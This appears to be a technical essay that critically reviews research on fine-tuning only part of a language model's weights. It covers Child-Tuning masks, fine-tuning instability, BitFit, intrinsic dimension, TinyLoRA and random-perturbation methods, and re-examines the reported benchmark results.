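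Redrawing the mask adds noise to the gradients. The method divides the surviving gradients by p to keep their average unchanged, so a weight with gradient g receives g/p with probability p and zero otherwise. This value has mean g and variance g²(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.2 the variance is 4g².

Xu and colleagues tested both variants on four GLUE tasks with between 2,500 and 8,500 training examples each: CoLA (grammaticality), RTE, MRPC (paraphrases) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are in meaning). They used the large versions of four language models and averaged ten runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. They kept each model's default settings except the learning rate, which they chose from ten values. The scores come from GLUE's development sets, the labelled examples meant for tuning, because GLUE limits how often researchers can submit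 to its hidden test sets.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Fixed Fisher mask | Mask redrawn each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.42 | 79.92 | 79.29 |
| XLNet | 77.11 | 79.19 | 78.56 |
| RoBERTa | 83.99 | 84.50 | 83.90 |
| ELECTRA | 77.62 | 86.22 | 83.89 |

The fixed mask beat full fine-tuning on every model, but its trainable fraction was chosen from three options. If the same development scores guided that choice, which seems likely, the fixed mask had more chances than full fine-tuning to score well by luck.

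In a second experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 examples from MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it on five other sets of sentence pairs. The average score on those sets was 67.88 after full fine-tuning and 69.41 with the fixed mask. But the fixed mask also raised the score on MNLI itself, from 75.30 to 76.61. It therefore hardly helped the model cope with a change of source, since the drop from MNLI to the other sets was 7.4 points for full fine-tuning and 7.2 points for the fixed mask.

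A third experiment gave a larger difference. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MRPC, froze it, and trained only a new linear classifier on top for each of four other tasks. The average score on those tasks was 58.95 after full fine-tuning, 63.53 with the redrawn mask and 66.01 with the fixed one. The frozen weights evidently preserved features that other tasks could use. But the redrawn mask achieved about two thirds of the fixed mask's gain, even though its hypothesis space is as large as full fine-tuning's.

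### When full fine-tuning fails to train

ELECTRA's average gain of 8.60 points is by far the largest, and 8.34 of those points come from CoLA and STS-B. Full fine-tuning scored 47.42 on CoLA and 81.86 on STS-B, while the fixed mask scored 70.62 and 92.02. The gains on RTE and MRPC were 0.67 and 0.37.

The low scores look like averages that include a few runs that failed completely. A model that gives every CoLA sentence the same label scores 0 on that task's correlation scale. If three runs in ten did this and the other seven scored 70, the average would be 49. On STS-B, one run in ten at zero would lower an average of 92 to about 83. This is a reconstruction, since Xu and colleagues give only averages for ELECTRA, but later results in *Bi-Drop* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2023) support it. That team, which included Runxin Xu, the first author of the Child-Tuning paper, fine-tuned ELECTRA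 with the same batch sizes, numbers of passes and range of learning rates. Full fine-tuning scored 70.02 on CoLA, 91.91 on STS-B and 85.81 on average. Child-Tuning's average of 86.22 is 0.41 higher than that baseline.

Failed fine-tuning runs were already a known problem. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) counted a run as failed if its final accuracy was no higher than always giving the most common label would achieve. They fine-tuned BERT-large with its original recipe, using three passes over the data and 25 seeds per task. On CoLA the average score was 45.6, with a standard deviation of 25.6, and the best run reached 64.6. On RTE the average accuracy was 50.9%, below the 53% from always giving the most common label.

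Such failures are not overfitting, because an overfitted model does well on its training data. In the failed RTE runs, the models did badly on both training and held-out data, and the training loss stayed close to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is what a two-way classifier gets by guessing. Mosbach and colleagues found that the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, so only the top layers kept changing.

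One cause was a detail of the optimiser. Adam's running averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the standard algorithm corrects for this. The correction amounts to multiplying the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The original BERT recipe left this correction out, which made some early steps more than six times larger than in standard Adam. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three. They still updated every weight, and the average CoLA score rose to 62.1, with a standard deviation of 1.8, and the average RTE score to 67.3.

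They also tested the common belief that small datasets cause the instability. They cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each, and many more runs failed when they trained for three passes over the data. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA. Most of the extra failures therefore came from training for too few steps, although the smaller datasets still gave lower development scores than the full ones.

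Longer training did not reduce development accuracy either, even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001, across 450 BERT models fine-tuned on RTE. At that loss, a model gets essentially every training example right, while the average accuracy on unseen examples was about two thirds. Stopping earlier would not have produced a better model, despite this generalisation gap of over 30 points.

Failed runs can't explain the 1.50 points that the fixed mask gained on BERT. Full fine-tuning scored 63.13 on CoLA and 70.18 on RTE in that comparison, slightly better than the repaired recipe of Mosbach and colleagues (on a different version of BERT), so few of its runs can have failed. On ELECTRA, the mask may have prevented some failures, since the masked runs averaged 70.62 on CoLA, too high for any of them to have scored zero. Preventing failures is an advantage for anyone who can do only one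 run, but it comes from steadier optimisation rather than less overfitting.

### Is it the size of the hypothesis space?

Xu and colleagues ran two controls on BERT with masks that stayed fixed during training, one selecting weights at random and the other selecting the weights with the lowest Fisher information. Full fine-tuning averaged 78.42 over the four tasks, compared with 78.61 for the random mask, 73.13 for the lowest-Fisher mask and 79.79 for the usual highest-Fisher mask. The highest-Fisher score is slightly lower than in the main comparison.

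They take the random mask's gain of 0.18 as support for the idea that a smaller hypothesis space reduces overfitting. This support is weak because most of the gain comes from RTE, where the score rose by 0.51 points. The RTE development set has 277 examples, so a single example changes the score by 0.36 points.

If the size of the hypothesis space determined the score, the random and highest-Fisher masks should have scored about the same. Most of the gain on BERT evidently came from which weights were free to change. The fourth step fails for the lowest-Fisher mask, which leaves as many weights free as the others but scored more than five points below full fine-tuning.

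The random mask may have done worse because its learning rate was too low. Xu and Zhang later found a rule for random masks, which implies that a mask covering 10% to 30% of the weights needs a learning rate about three to ten times as high as full fine-tuning. The search went up to 0.0001, five times BERT's usual rate, which would have covered much of that range if the rate was tuned separately for the random mask. In later tests on slices of weight matrices and on LoRA, random weights also did about as well as important ones, so the advantage of Fisher masks may not carry over to other methods.

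If freezing works by reducing overfitting, it should help more when there are fewer examples. With 1,000 training examples for each of eight GLUE tasks, Xu and colleagues report an average of 72.29 for full fine-tuning and 74.53 for the fixed mask, which is, as expected, a larger gain than on the full datasets. But MNLI alone, where the score rose from 55.72 to 62.93, accounts for 0.90 of the 2.24 points. BERT's standard three passes over 1,000 examples take fewer than 190 steps, and Mosbach and colleagues saw many runs fail with training that short, so some of the gain may again be due to optimisation.

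When Tong and colleagues repeated the test, the fixed mask's advantage was 1.57 points with 1,000 examples and 1.15 with 500. On MNLI with 500 examples, the mask did slightly worse than full fine-tuning (45.74 against 46.44). They attribute this to the Fisher estimate, which also needs data. Choosing a mask from the data is a form of learning, so it can also go wrong when there is very little data.

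### Holding all the weights back without freezing any

Freezing is a crude way to keep a model close to its pretrained weights. A distance penalty lets every weight change but adds a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from θ0. In RecAdam, this penalty dominates early in training and the task loss dominates later. Mixout randomly resets a share of the weights, anywhere from 10% to 80%, to their pretrained values during training. Unlike freezing, these methods don't rule out any Δ in advance.

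Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can have much the same effect as a mask. Take a single weight with pretrained value w0, and suppose the task's loss is ½a(w − w*)², where w* is the value that fits the data best and the curvature a sets how sharply the loss rises away from it. Adding a squared penalty ½λ(w − w0)² moves the minimum to a fraction a/(a + λ) of the way from w0 to w*. With λ = 1, a weight with a = 10 moves 91% of the way, and one with a = 0.1 moves 9%. The penalty therefore holds back the weights that hardly affect the loss and lets the important ones move. Fisher information is a common estimate of this curvature, so the fixed mask in Child-Tuning follows roughly the same rule, except that it freezes the less important weights completely and leaves the rest free to move.

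The two research teams both compared these methods on BERT-large, with ten seeds and the same four tasks.

| Method | Average in Xu and colleagues | Average in Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 78.42 | 78.71 |
| Distance penalty | 79.09 | 79.12 |
| RecAdam | 79.17 | 79.28 |
| Mixout | 79.26 | 79.36 |
| Only the top layers trainable | 78.65 | 79.37 |
| Child-Tuning, fixed mask | 79.92 | 79.49 |

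Child-Tuning beat Mixout by 0.66 points in the original comparison but by only 0.13 in the repeat, a margin smaller than the difference between the two teams' results for full fine-tuning. In the repeat, the distance penalty alone achieved about half of Child-Tuning's gain, and Mixout achieved most of it. Tong and colleagues also tested R-Drop, which trains every weight and scored 79.96. It runs each example through the model twice, with different random parts switched off each time, and penalises disagreement between the two outputs. At best, then, Child-Tuning does about as well on BERT as other good forms of regularisation.

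Mixout did not fix the failed runs. With 25 seeds, Mosbach and colleagues measured an average CoLA score of 51.9 for Mixout (standard deviation 20.9) and 62.1 for their own recipe. Their recipe also had the higher average on RTE and MRPC, although Mixout produced the best single RTE run, at 74.4%.

Stopping training early and lowering the learning rate are simpler ways to restrain fine-tuning. Early stopping offered little benefit on RTE, where longer training never reduced development accuracy. A smaller learning rate helped when combined with more training steps, and made fine-tuning much more stable even without the correction to Adam. Neither method requires choosing which weights to train, so a fair test of partial fine-tuning should compare it with full fine-tuning at a well-chosen learning rate and training length.

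### The argument from flat minima

Xu and colleagues can't defend their redrawn mask by the size of its hypothesis space, so they argue from flat minima instead. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. It is flat if nearby settings have almost the same loss, and sharp if the loss rises steeply around it. The loss function on new data is slightly shifted from the one on the training data. This shift should raise the loss only a little at a flat minimum, but could raise it a lot at a sharp one.

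They argue that noise leads to flat minima in the following way. At a minimum, the average gradient over the training data is zero, but the gradient from one small batch is not. With batch size B, learning rate η and variance σ² between the gradients of single examples, the update to each weight has variance η²σ²/(pB). Setting p to 0.25 with a batch of 16 therefore gives as much noise as full fine-tuning (p = 1) with a batch of 4. A random step of length v along a direction with curvature ρ raises the loss by ½ρv², so a step of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 if it is 100. Large random steps throw training out of sharp minima, so it can settle only where the curvature is below a limit that falls as the noise grows.

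The proof assumes plain gradient descent with Gaussian noise, but the experiments used AdamW, and the paper includes no measurements of flatness. The argument also covers only the redrawn mask, because the fixed mask, which scored higher on all four models, adds no such noise.

Even when training finds a flat minimum, the link to generalisation is unreliable. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and several related methods on ten pretrained models, defining the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, full fine-tuning of an image model reached the sharpest minimum and had the lowest accuracy, but it also had the smallest gap. The method with the smoothest loss around its minimum had the largest gap. On OfficeHome, another image dataset, full fine-tuning again reached the sharpest minimum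 but had the largest gap, as the flat-minima argument predicts. Cadenhead and colleagues conclude that sharpness and the measured gap mostly contradict each other in fine-tuned models. They judged sharpness from plots of the loss along only two directions in a space with millions of dimensions, so a better measure of flatness might predict the gap more accurately.

Falissard, Guigue and Soulier (2023), in *Improving generalization in large language models by learning prefix subspaces*, adapted prefix tuning, which freezes the model and trains extra vectors that its attention layers process alongside the text. They trained six sets of vectors together so that random mixtures of the six would perform well, then kept the central mixture as the final model. The aim was to end in the middle of a wide low-loss region instead of at its edge. With 500 labelled examples, this beat every baseline,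 including ordinary prefix tuning, which can express the same functions but searches for them differently. Some of the gain may come from their use of the random mixtures to get steadier validation scores.

Falissard and colleagues also criticise how researchers run small-data experiments. Some earlier researchers tuned their methods on validation sets of 1,000 examples while training on as few as 100, but someone with so little training data wouldn't have another 1,000 labelled examples. An unrealistically large validation set benefits any method with an extra setting to tune, such as the fraction of parameters to train. Falissard and colleagues instead split each small sample 70/30 into training and validation data.

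### Training only the bias terms

Most layers in these language models compute Wx + b, where W is a large matrix and b is a short vector of constants called bias terms. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) froze the matrices and trained only the bias terms and a new final classification layer. The bias terms make up 0.08% to 0.09% of the weights in the models it used, which is less than a hundredth of the share that Child-Tuning updates.

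On GLUE's development sets, BERT-large averaged 84.1 with full fine-tuning and 84.2 with BitFit, but the results varied with dataset size. BitFit was ahead on RTE (73.2 against 71.9, with 2,500 training examples), MRPC (91.7 against 90.7, with 3,700) and CoLA (63.6 against 62.2, with 8,500). It was behind on the two largest datasets, MNLI (84.4 against 85.5) and QQP (85.4 against 87.5), which each have more than 360,000 examples. GLUE's tasks differ in more than size, so Ben-Zaken and colleagues also trained BERT-base on increasingly large portions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. BitFit did better on the small portions and full fine-tuning on the large ones. Because the task stays the same, this is the best support in these experiments for a benefit that depends on the amount of data.

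They also report that full fine-tuning usually reached nearly 100% training accuracy, and that BitFit had a substantially smaller generalisation gap. On the small datasets, BitFit therefore met both conditions for reducing overfitting, because its gap was smaller and its development score was no lower.

The advantage was weaker on GLUE's hidden test sets. The comparison there used full fine-tuning results from two earlier papers, and BitFit clearly beat both on only one small task, RTE (72.0 against 70.1 and 71.2). On STS-B it scored 85.5 against 87.6 and 86.6, although it had been slightly ahead on the development set. BitFit's lead on the RTE development set is also uncertain, because its scores there had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

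The choice of weights mattered here too. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained a random subset of BERT-base's parameters, equal in number to its bias terms. It averaged 78.5, compared with 82.4 for the bias terms and 82.3 for full fine-tuning. Randomly chosen complete rows and columns averaged 79.5. The random subsets may again have scored lower because of the learning rate, since Xu and Zhang's rule implies that a mask this sparse needs a rate about a thousand times the usual.

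### Recent measurements of the gap

In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification*, Chen, Lowe and Zinn (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, an image model with 87 million weights, to tell apart 394 font variants using about 226,000 computer-generated images. After 50 passes over the data, full fine-tuning reached 93.4% accuracy, while rank-8 LoRA, which trained about 1% as many weights, reached 98.7%. The gap between validation and training loss kept widening under full fine-tuning but stayed narrow under LoRA. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of full fine-tuning to overfitting.

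Their other results make that explanation doubtful. Full fine-tuning kept improving with more training, reaching 95.9%, so the widening gap did not mean that the model was getting worse on unseen images. ResNet-50, an older image network with 25.6 million weights, scored 98.8% when they trained every weight, as good as LoRA. They also used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every method where they could. If full fine-tuning again works best at about a tenth of LoRA's rate, fully fine-tuning DINOv2 at 0.00001 might have closed much of the difference.

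The same experiment shows that a hypothesis space can be too small. Training only a new final layer (a linear probe) gave 36.6%. The frozen model's features were enough to rule out many wrong answers but not to separate the fonts, and no setting of the final layer could fix that.

The gaps that Cadenhead and colleagues measured on language models do not consistently favour either partial or full fine-tuning. They took each model at the point in training where its validation loss was lowest and averaged three runs. The first row below is an image model, for comparison.

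| Model and task | Gap, full fine-tuning | Gap, LoRA | Score, full fine-tuning | Score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, OfficeHome images | 0.485 | 0.070 | 79.68 | 80.13 |
| DeBERTa v2 XXL, paraphrases | 0.061 | 0.020 | 94.69 | 94.97 |
| GPT-2 small, text generation | 0.165 | 0.193 | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning about relations | 2.53 | 2.66 | 50.29 | 48.7 |

The GPT-2 scores are perplexities, where lower is better; the others are accuracies. LoRA has the smaller gap in the first two rows and full fine-tuning in the last two. In each row, the method with the smaller gap also has the better score. The differences in score are small even where the gaps differ by a factor of seven. On DeepSeek-Coder, a model for writing programs, full fine-tuning again had a smaller gap than LoRA (0.035 against 0.047), but its accuracy was poor.

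LoRA also had no advantage in an experiment with very small datasets. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models with 1 to 4 billion weights on made-up rankings, such as nine sports teams in order of strength. They trained the models only on the likely winner between neighbours in the ranking, which is eight facts for nine teams, and tested them on teams further apart. The models generally did well, and both full fine-tuning and a linear probe generally did better than LoRA. If overfitting were the main problem with so few facts, full fine-tuning should have done worst.

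They then added an exception to the ranking, in which team 6 beats team 4. They penalised the linear probe for moving away from its starting values and varied the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model learned the wrong answer for some of the training pairs around the exception. It also made systematic errors on new pairs, such as picking team 7 over team 3, even though neither team was involved in the exception. Their theory predicts both errors because the penalty discourages memorising the exception as a special case, so the exception distorts the ranking of the other teams instead. The penalty made the model worse at combining what it had learned, although holding the weights close to their starting values often helps on data like the training data.

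## How few trainable numbers a task can need

On a thousand examples of a fairly easy task, random masks needed about 130,000 trainable weights to match full fine-tuning. Other ways of restricting fine-tuning need only a few hundred trainable numbers, and one needs only 13. The smaller counts come partly from a lower standard of success and partly from updates that make better use of what the pretrained model contains.

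### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable values, mapped into the full weight space, that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning's performance. Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed the measure in 2018, and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to pretrained language models two years later. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune all the weights and record the score, say 85%.
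2. Set the target at 90% of that score, here 76.5%.
3. Choose a number d and set d trainable values to zero, so that the model starts at θ0. Train only those values, which a fixed random projection turns into changes to every weight.
4. Repeat with other values of d. The smallest d that reaches the target is the intrinsic dimension, written d90.

For each model and dataset, they trained with 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000 and tried four learning rates for each. The projection also covered the final classification layer, so only the d numbers were trained. One random seed is enough to rebuild the whole projection, so each fine-tuned model takes only d + 1 numbers to store.

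| Model | d90 on MRPC (3,700 examples) | d90 on QQP (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

QQP, a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, has about a hundred times as many examples as MRPC, but RoBERTa-large needs less than four times as many trainable values for it. The figures come from a version of the method that uses some of the d values as scaling factors, one per layer, so training can concentrate on the layers that matter. Without those factors, RoBERTa-large needs 322 values on MRPC.

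A random projection can work because many different settings of the weights solve the same task. Suppose a model has three weights, starts at (0, 0, 0), and solves its task whenever w1 + w2 + w3 = 1. The solutions form a plane, and almost every line through the starting point crosses it, so one trainable number, the distance along a random line, is enough. Now suppose the task also requires w1 − w2 = 2. The solutions then form a line. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss it, but a random plane will almost certainly cross it, so the task needs two numbers. With a billion weights and the same two conditions, it would still need two. In this simplified picture, d is the number of conditions that the task places on the weights.

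Reaching 90% of a score is much weaker than matching it. In the example above, the error rate rises from 15% to 23.5%. If always giving the more common answer would score 68%, full fine-tuning gains 17 points over that and the d90 model gains half as much, 8.5 points. The target also depends on how well full fine-tuning does, so it is easier when a model learns a task badly. However, the measured dimensions are upper limits, because directions chosen better than at random might reach the same target with fewer values.

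Aghajanyan and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured d90 on six datasets after every 10,000 steps. d90 fell throughout pretraining, although pretraining never used those datasets. At each point, easy tasks such as judging the tone of Yelp reviews needed fewer values than ANLI, a deliberately difficult set of inference questions. When they compared more than a dozen published models on MRPC, the larger ones generally needed fewer values. They lacked the resources to train one design at many sizes, so these models also differ in pretraining data and method.

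They interpret the d values as a description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model. The more the model contains, the shorter the description can be. They also found that checkpoints with a lower d90 had higher accuracy on unseen data and a smaller relative generalisation gap, and they derived a bound on test error that depends on d rather than the model's full size. The correlation is weak evidence that training fewer numbers reduces overfitting, because the checkpoints come from a single pretraining run and longer pretraining both lowers d90 and raises accuracy.

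### TinyLoRA

LoRA can't get down to a few hundred trainable numbers, because even at rank 1 it trains two vectors for each matrix, one with an entry per row and one with an entry per column. For a model with 8 billion weights, this adds up to about 3 million numbers. TinyLoRA, a method from Morris and colleagues, removes this limit in four steps.

1. Factor each pretrained matrix W into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are directions in the input, the columns of U are directions in the output, and Σ gives the strength with which W turns each input direction into its output direction. Keep only the r strongest pairs. Morris and colleagues found that r = 2 worked best.
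2. Build the update from these same directions, as UΣRVᵀ, where R is a small r by r matrix. With r = 2, the update measures the input along two directions, mixes the two measurements according to R, and adds the result along two output directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains R itself.
3. Replace R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, v1P1 + v2P2 + … + vuPu, and train only the weights v1 to vu.
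4. Use the same v in many matrices. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers with seven suitable matrices in each, so even one number per matrix would make 560. If every matrix shares one v, the total is u, which can be as small as 1.

The full rule for a matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v1P1 + … + vuPu)Vᵀ

The random projection of Aghajanyan and colleagues spreads a change over random directions, while TinyLoRA changes how the model uses directions that pretraining has made important.

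Morris and colleagues ran their main test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school-level maths word problems. The RL method was GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem. They sampled four answers per problem and rewarded those that exactly matched the correct result. They tried seven learning rates at each update size and averaged three runs.

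| Trainable numbers | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes. Under RL, training even a single number raised accuracy by about 4 points, whereas SFT worked best with at least a million trained numbers.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the update has to store. In SFT, it has to store the phrasing and layout of the training examples as well as their reasoning, because nothing in the data marks which tokens matter. In RL, the only outside information is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. Features of the answers that are unrelated to correctness tend to cancel out over many attempts.

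This explanation leaves out that the SFT runs used solutions someone else wrote, while RL uses the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs, and a later experiment suggests that it does. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL with a rank-64 LoRA. They then trained a TinyLoRA version of the same model to imitate that teacher. The TinyLoRA student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied a target probability for every token in them. On maths problems, this gave about 10% higher training reward than applying RL to the TinyLoRA model directly, in the same number of steps. A tiny update can therefore learn from token-by-token targets when the text is close to what the model would write anyway. Unfamiliar text is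 probably a large part of why SFT needed so many trainable parameters on GSM8K.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, but Zhu and colleagues also tested programming, general knowledge and the translation of questions into database queries. In these four areas, the TinyLoRA student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, even with each trained number rounded to one of five values. Imitation and rounding together lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in every area except database queries.

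### Harder problems and a borrowed baseline

Morris and colleagues then trained on 8,523 difficult problems and tested on six benchmarks, GSM8K again and five harder ones. The averages include GSM8K.

| Trainable numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
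| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

The 13-number update achieves about 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the 196-number update about 87%. By the d90 standard, 13 numbers would already be enough, because the threshold is 49.7, which is 90% of the full fine-tuning score of 55.2. The standard is not useful on GSM8K alone, because the model scores 88.2 before fine-tuning. That is already above 90% of the fully fine-tuned score, so the intrinsic dimension would be zero.

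The untrained model scores 88.2 on GSM8K in this table but 76 in the earlier experiment because Morris and colleagues copied the table's first and last rows from another study. That study, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), applied RL to open models and tested them in its own way. Small changes to the prompt or the expected answer format can shift GSM8K scores by many points, so the two baselines are not comparable. The copied rows may also be mislabeled, which would be a worse problem. *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained base models, which have had no instruction tuning, but the table labels the rows as the instruction-tuned model. If the copied scores belong to the base model, part of TinyLoRA's apparent gain comes from instruction tuning, and full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model might score higher than 55.2.

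The benchmarks are also small. On AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for strong secondary-school students, the results from training 196 numbers and from full fine-tuning differ by one question. I trust the broad pattern, that training a few hundred numbers recovers most of the gain, more than the 87% figure.

Small updates did worse on a smaller model, as we would expect from the intrinsic dimension results. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 numbers raised the average score from 32.7 to 37.1, only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Training 504 numbers raised it to 46.1, compared with 48.0 for full fine-tuning.

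### Random changes that improve a large model

If a handful of trained numbers can improve a model this much, good settings of the weights must be easy to reach from the pretrained ones. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise of about 0.001 to every weight of a pretrained model and measuring its accuracy. On GSM8K, the share of random changes that left Qwen2.5 at least as accurate as before rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Most changes that helped with one task hurt others.

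They turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which uses no gradients. It makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of the model, scores each on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. These 50 models then answer each test question, and the most common answer is used. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%. With the same amount of training compute, the RL methods PPO and GRPO reached 69.0% and 68.5%. On GSM8K, RandOpt scored 89.5%, PPO 88.4% and GRPO 87.0%. RandOpt did worse than GRPO at classifying chemical reactions, scoring 43.0% to GRPO's 51.0%.

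RandOpt changes every weight, but its update takes very little space to store. Anyone with the pretrained model and the random number generator can rebuild it from the list of selected seeds. Identifying 50 seeds out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, roughly twice the size of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers.

The comparison with RL favours RandOpt, because RandOpt answers each question 50 times while the RL models answer once. When Gan and Isola also gave the RL models 50 votes, those models reached about 79% on Countdown. For RandOpt, keeping only the best copy worked much less well than voting. Gan and Isola also found that, of the 31.3 points RandOpt added to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, 19.0 came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in a format the marking program rejected, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong.

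In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then repeated the experiment without changing the weights. They added a fixed random bias to each copy's output scores, one number for each token in the vocabulary, so that each copy slightly favored different tokens. They kept the selection and voting steps. With 1,000 random copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for changes to all the weights. With 5,000 copies, the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six.

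In some cases, even the random biases were unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the unchanged OLMo model and took a vote, which raised its Countdown score from 66.6% to 92.1%, slightly above RandOpt with 5,000 copies. Gan and Isola had measured only 66.8% for the same kind of vote, so their baseline was probably badly tuned. With smaller models, choosing the best copies still helped, because most of their answers were too unreliable for a vote to correct. These results show that RandOpt's success is poor evidence that useful settings lie close to the pretrained weights, though Dufour and colleagues don't deny that they do.

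A more direct check is to retest the best copies one by one, without voting. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, did this for GSM8K on 18 models. They made 300 randomly perturbed copies of each model at each of several noise levels, scored them on 32 problems and retested the best 20 on 64 others. In 12 of the 18 models, they found "experts", meaning copies that still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 points on the 64 retest problems.

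That count makes the effect look more common than it is. On average, a fifth of the 20 finalists passed, or about four copies out of 300. On ten of the 18 models, at most 3% of the finalists passed, and some of those may have passed by luck, since the test had only 64 problems. Six of the other eight models belong to the Qwen family. Gan and Isola's figure of 64% includes every change that does no harm, so both results can be right. Random changes to a large model are often harmless, and on some models a few of them help a lot.

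### Is the task simple, or was the ability already there?

So few numbers may be enough because the task is simple enough for any reasonable model to learn from a short instruction. Or the task may be hard, but the pretrained model could already do most of it and needed only a small adjustment to use that ability.

Comparing different models on the same task helps to separate the effect of the task's difficulty from the effect of pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that d90 fell during pretraining on the same six datasets, so something the model learned in pretraining must have reduced how many numbers needed training. Gan and Isola's method scored close to zero on untrained networks of every size. OLMo reached 92.1% on Countdown with no trained numbers, because the unchanged model already produced the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The difficulty of the task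 still matters, as the difference between Yelp and ANLI shows, but for maths word problems, pretraining fits better as the explanation.

Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the weights and that only the style of answering has to change, for instance by writing longer solutions. In their runs, updates with more trainable numbers generally led to longer answers and higher rewards. The share of RandOpt's gain that came from formatting supports this view. It also makes the achievement smaller, because some of what RL teaches with 13 numbers may be only how to present an answer.

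The model may also have the ability already because it saw the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that this happened to Qwen2.5 with widely used test problems, and warns that conclusions drawn from them may be unreliable. It names MATH-500, AMC and AIME, which are three of the six benchmarks in the TinyLoRA average. It also notes that RL gains on these tests seldom carry over to models like Llama. Morris and colleagues raise the same possibility for their own results, since Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five numbers, Llama barely improved. It reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500, so familiarity with the test can't explain everything, but the headline figure of 13 depends heavily on Qwen.

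Gröger and colleagues offer the clearest test of whether an ability was already present. Their "shift adapter" learns one vector per layer and adds it to the model's internal state at every position, whatever the input. Because the vector is always the same, the frozen model has to compute everything that distinguishes one answer from another. Averaged over 18 models and 17 tasks with labelled answers, the shift adapter scored 74.6%, rank-8 LoRA 74.5% and the untrained models 62.0%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable numbers and the LoRA has 9.2 million. (Full fine-tuning scored 71.8%, so the shared training settings may not have suited it.)

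They conclude that fine-tuning mostly activates abilities that pretraining has already built. Their tests on partly trained models support this. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2-7B could learn to answer in 40 or more of 42 non-Latin scripts with LoRA, but in only seven or eight with a shift adapter. After 105 billion tokens, the model had learned enough about the scripts for the shift adapter's constant push to work in 38 to 41 of them.

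They also taught models an arbitrary lookup table that pretraining could not have supplied, and the shift adapter reached 86% on it. Its forty thousand numbers can store new facts as well as steer the model, so a small update doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. The argument that it did is much stronger for TinyLoRA, because 26 bytes can't hold the answers to thousands of word problems.

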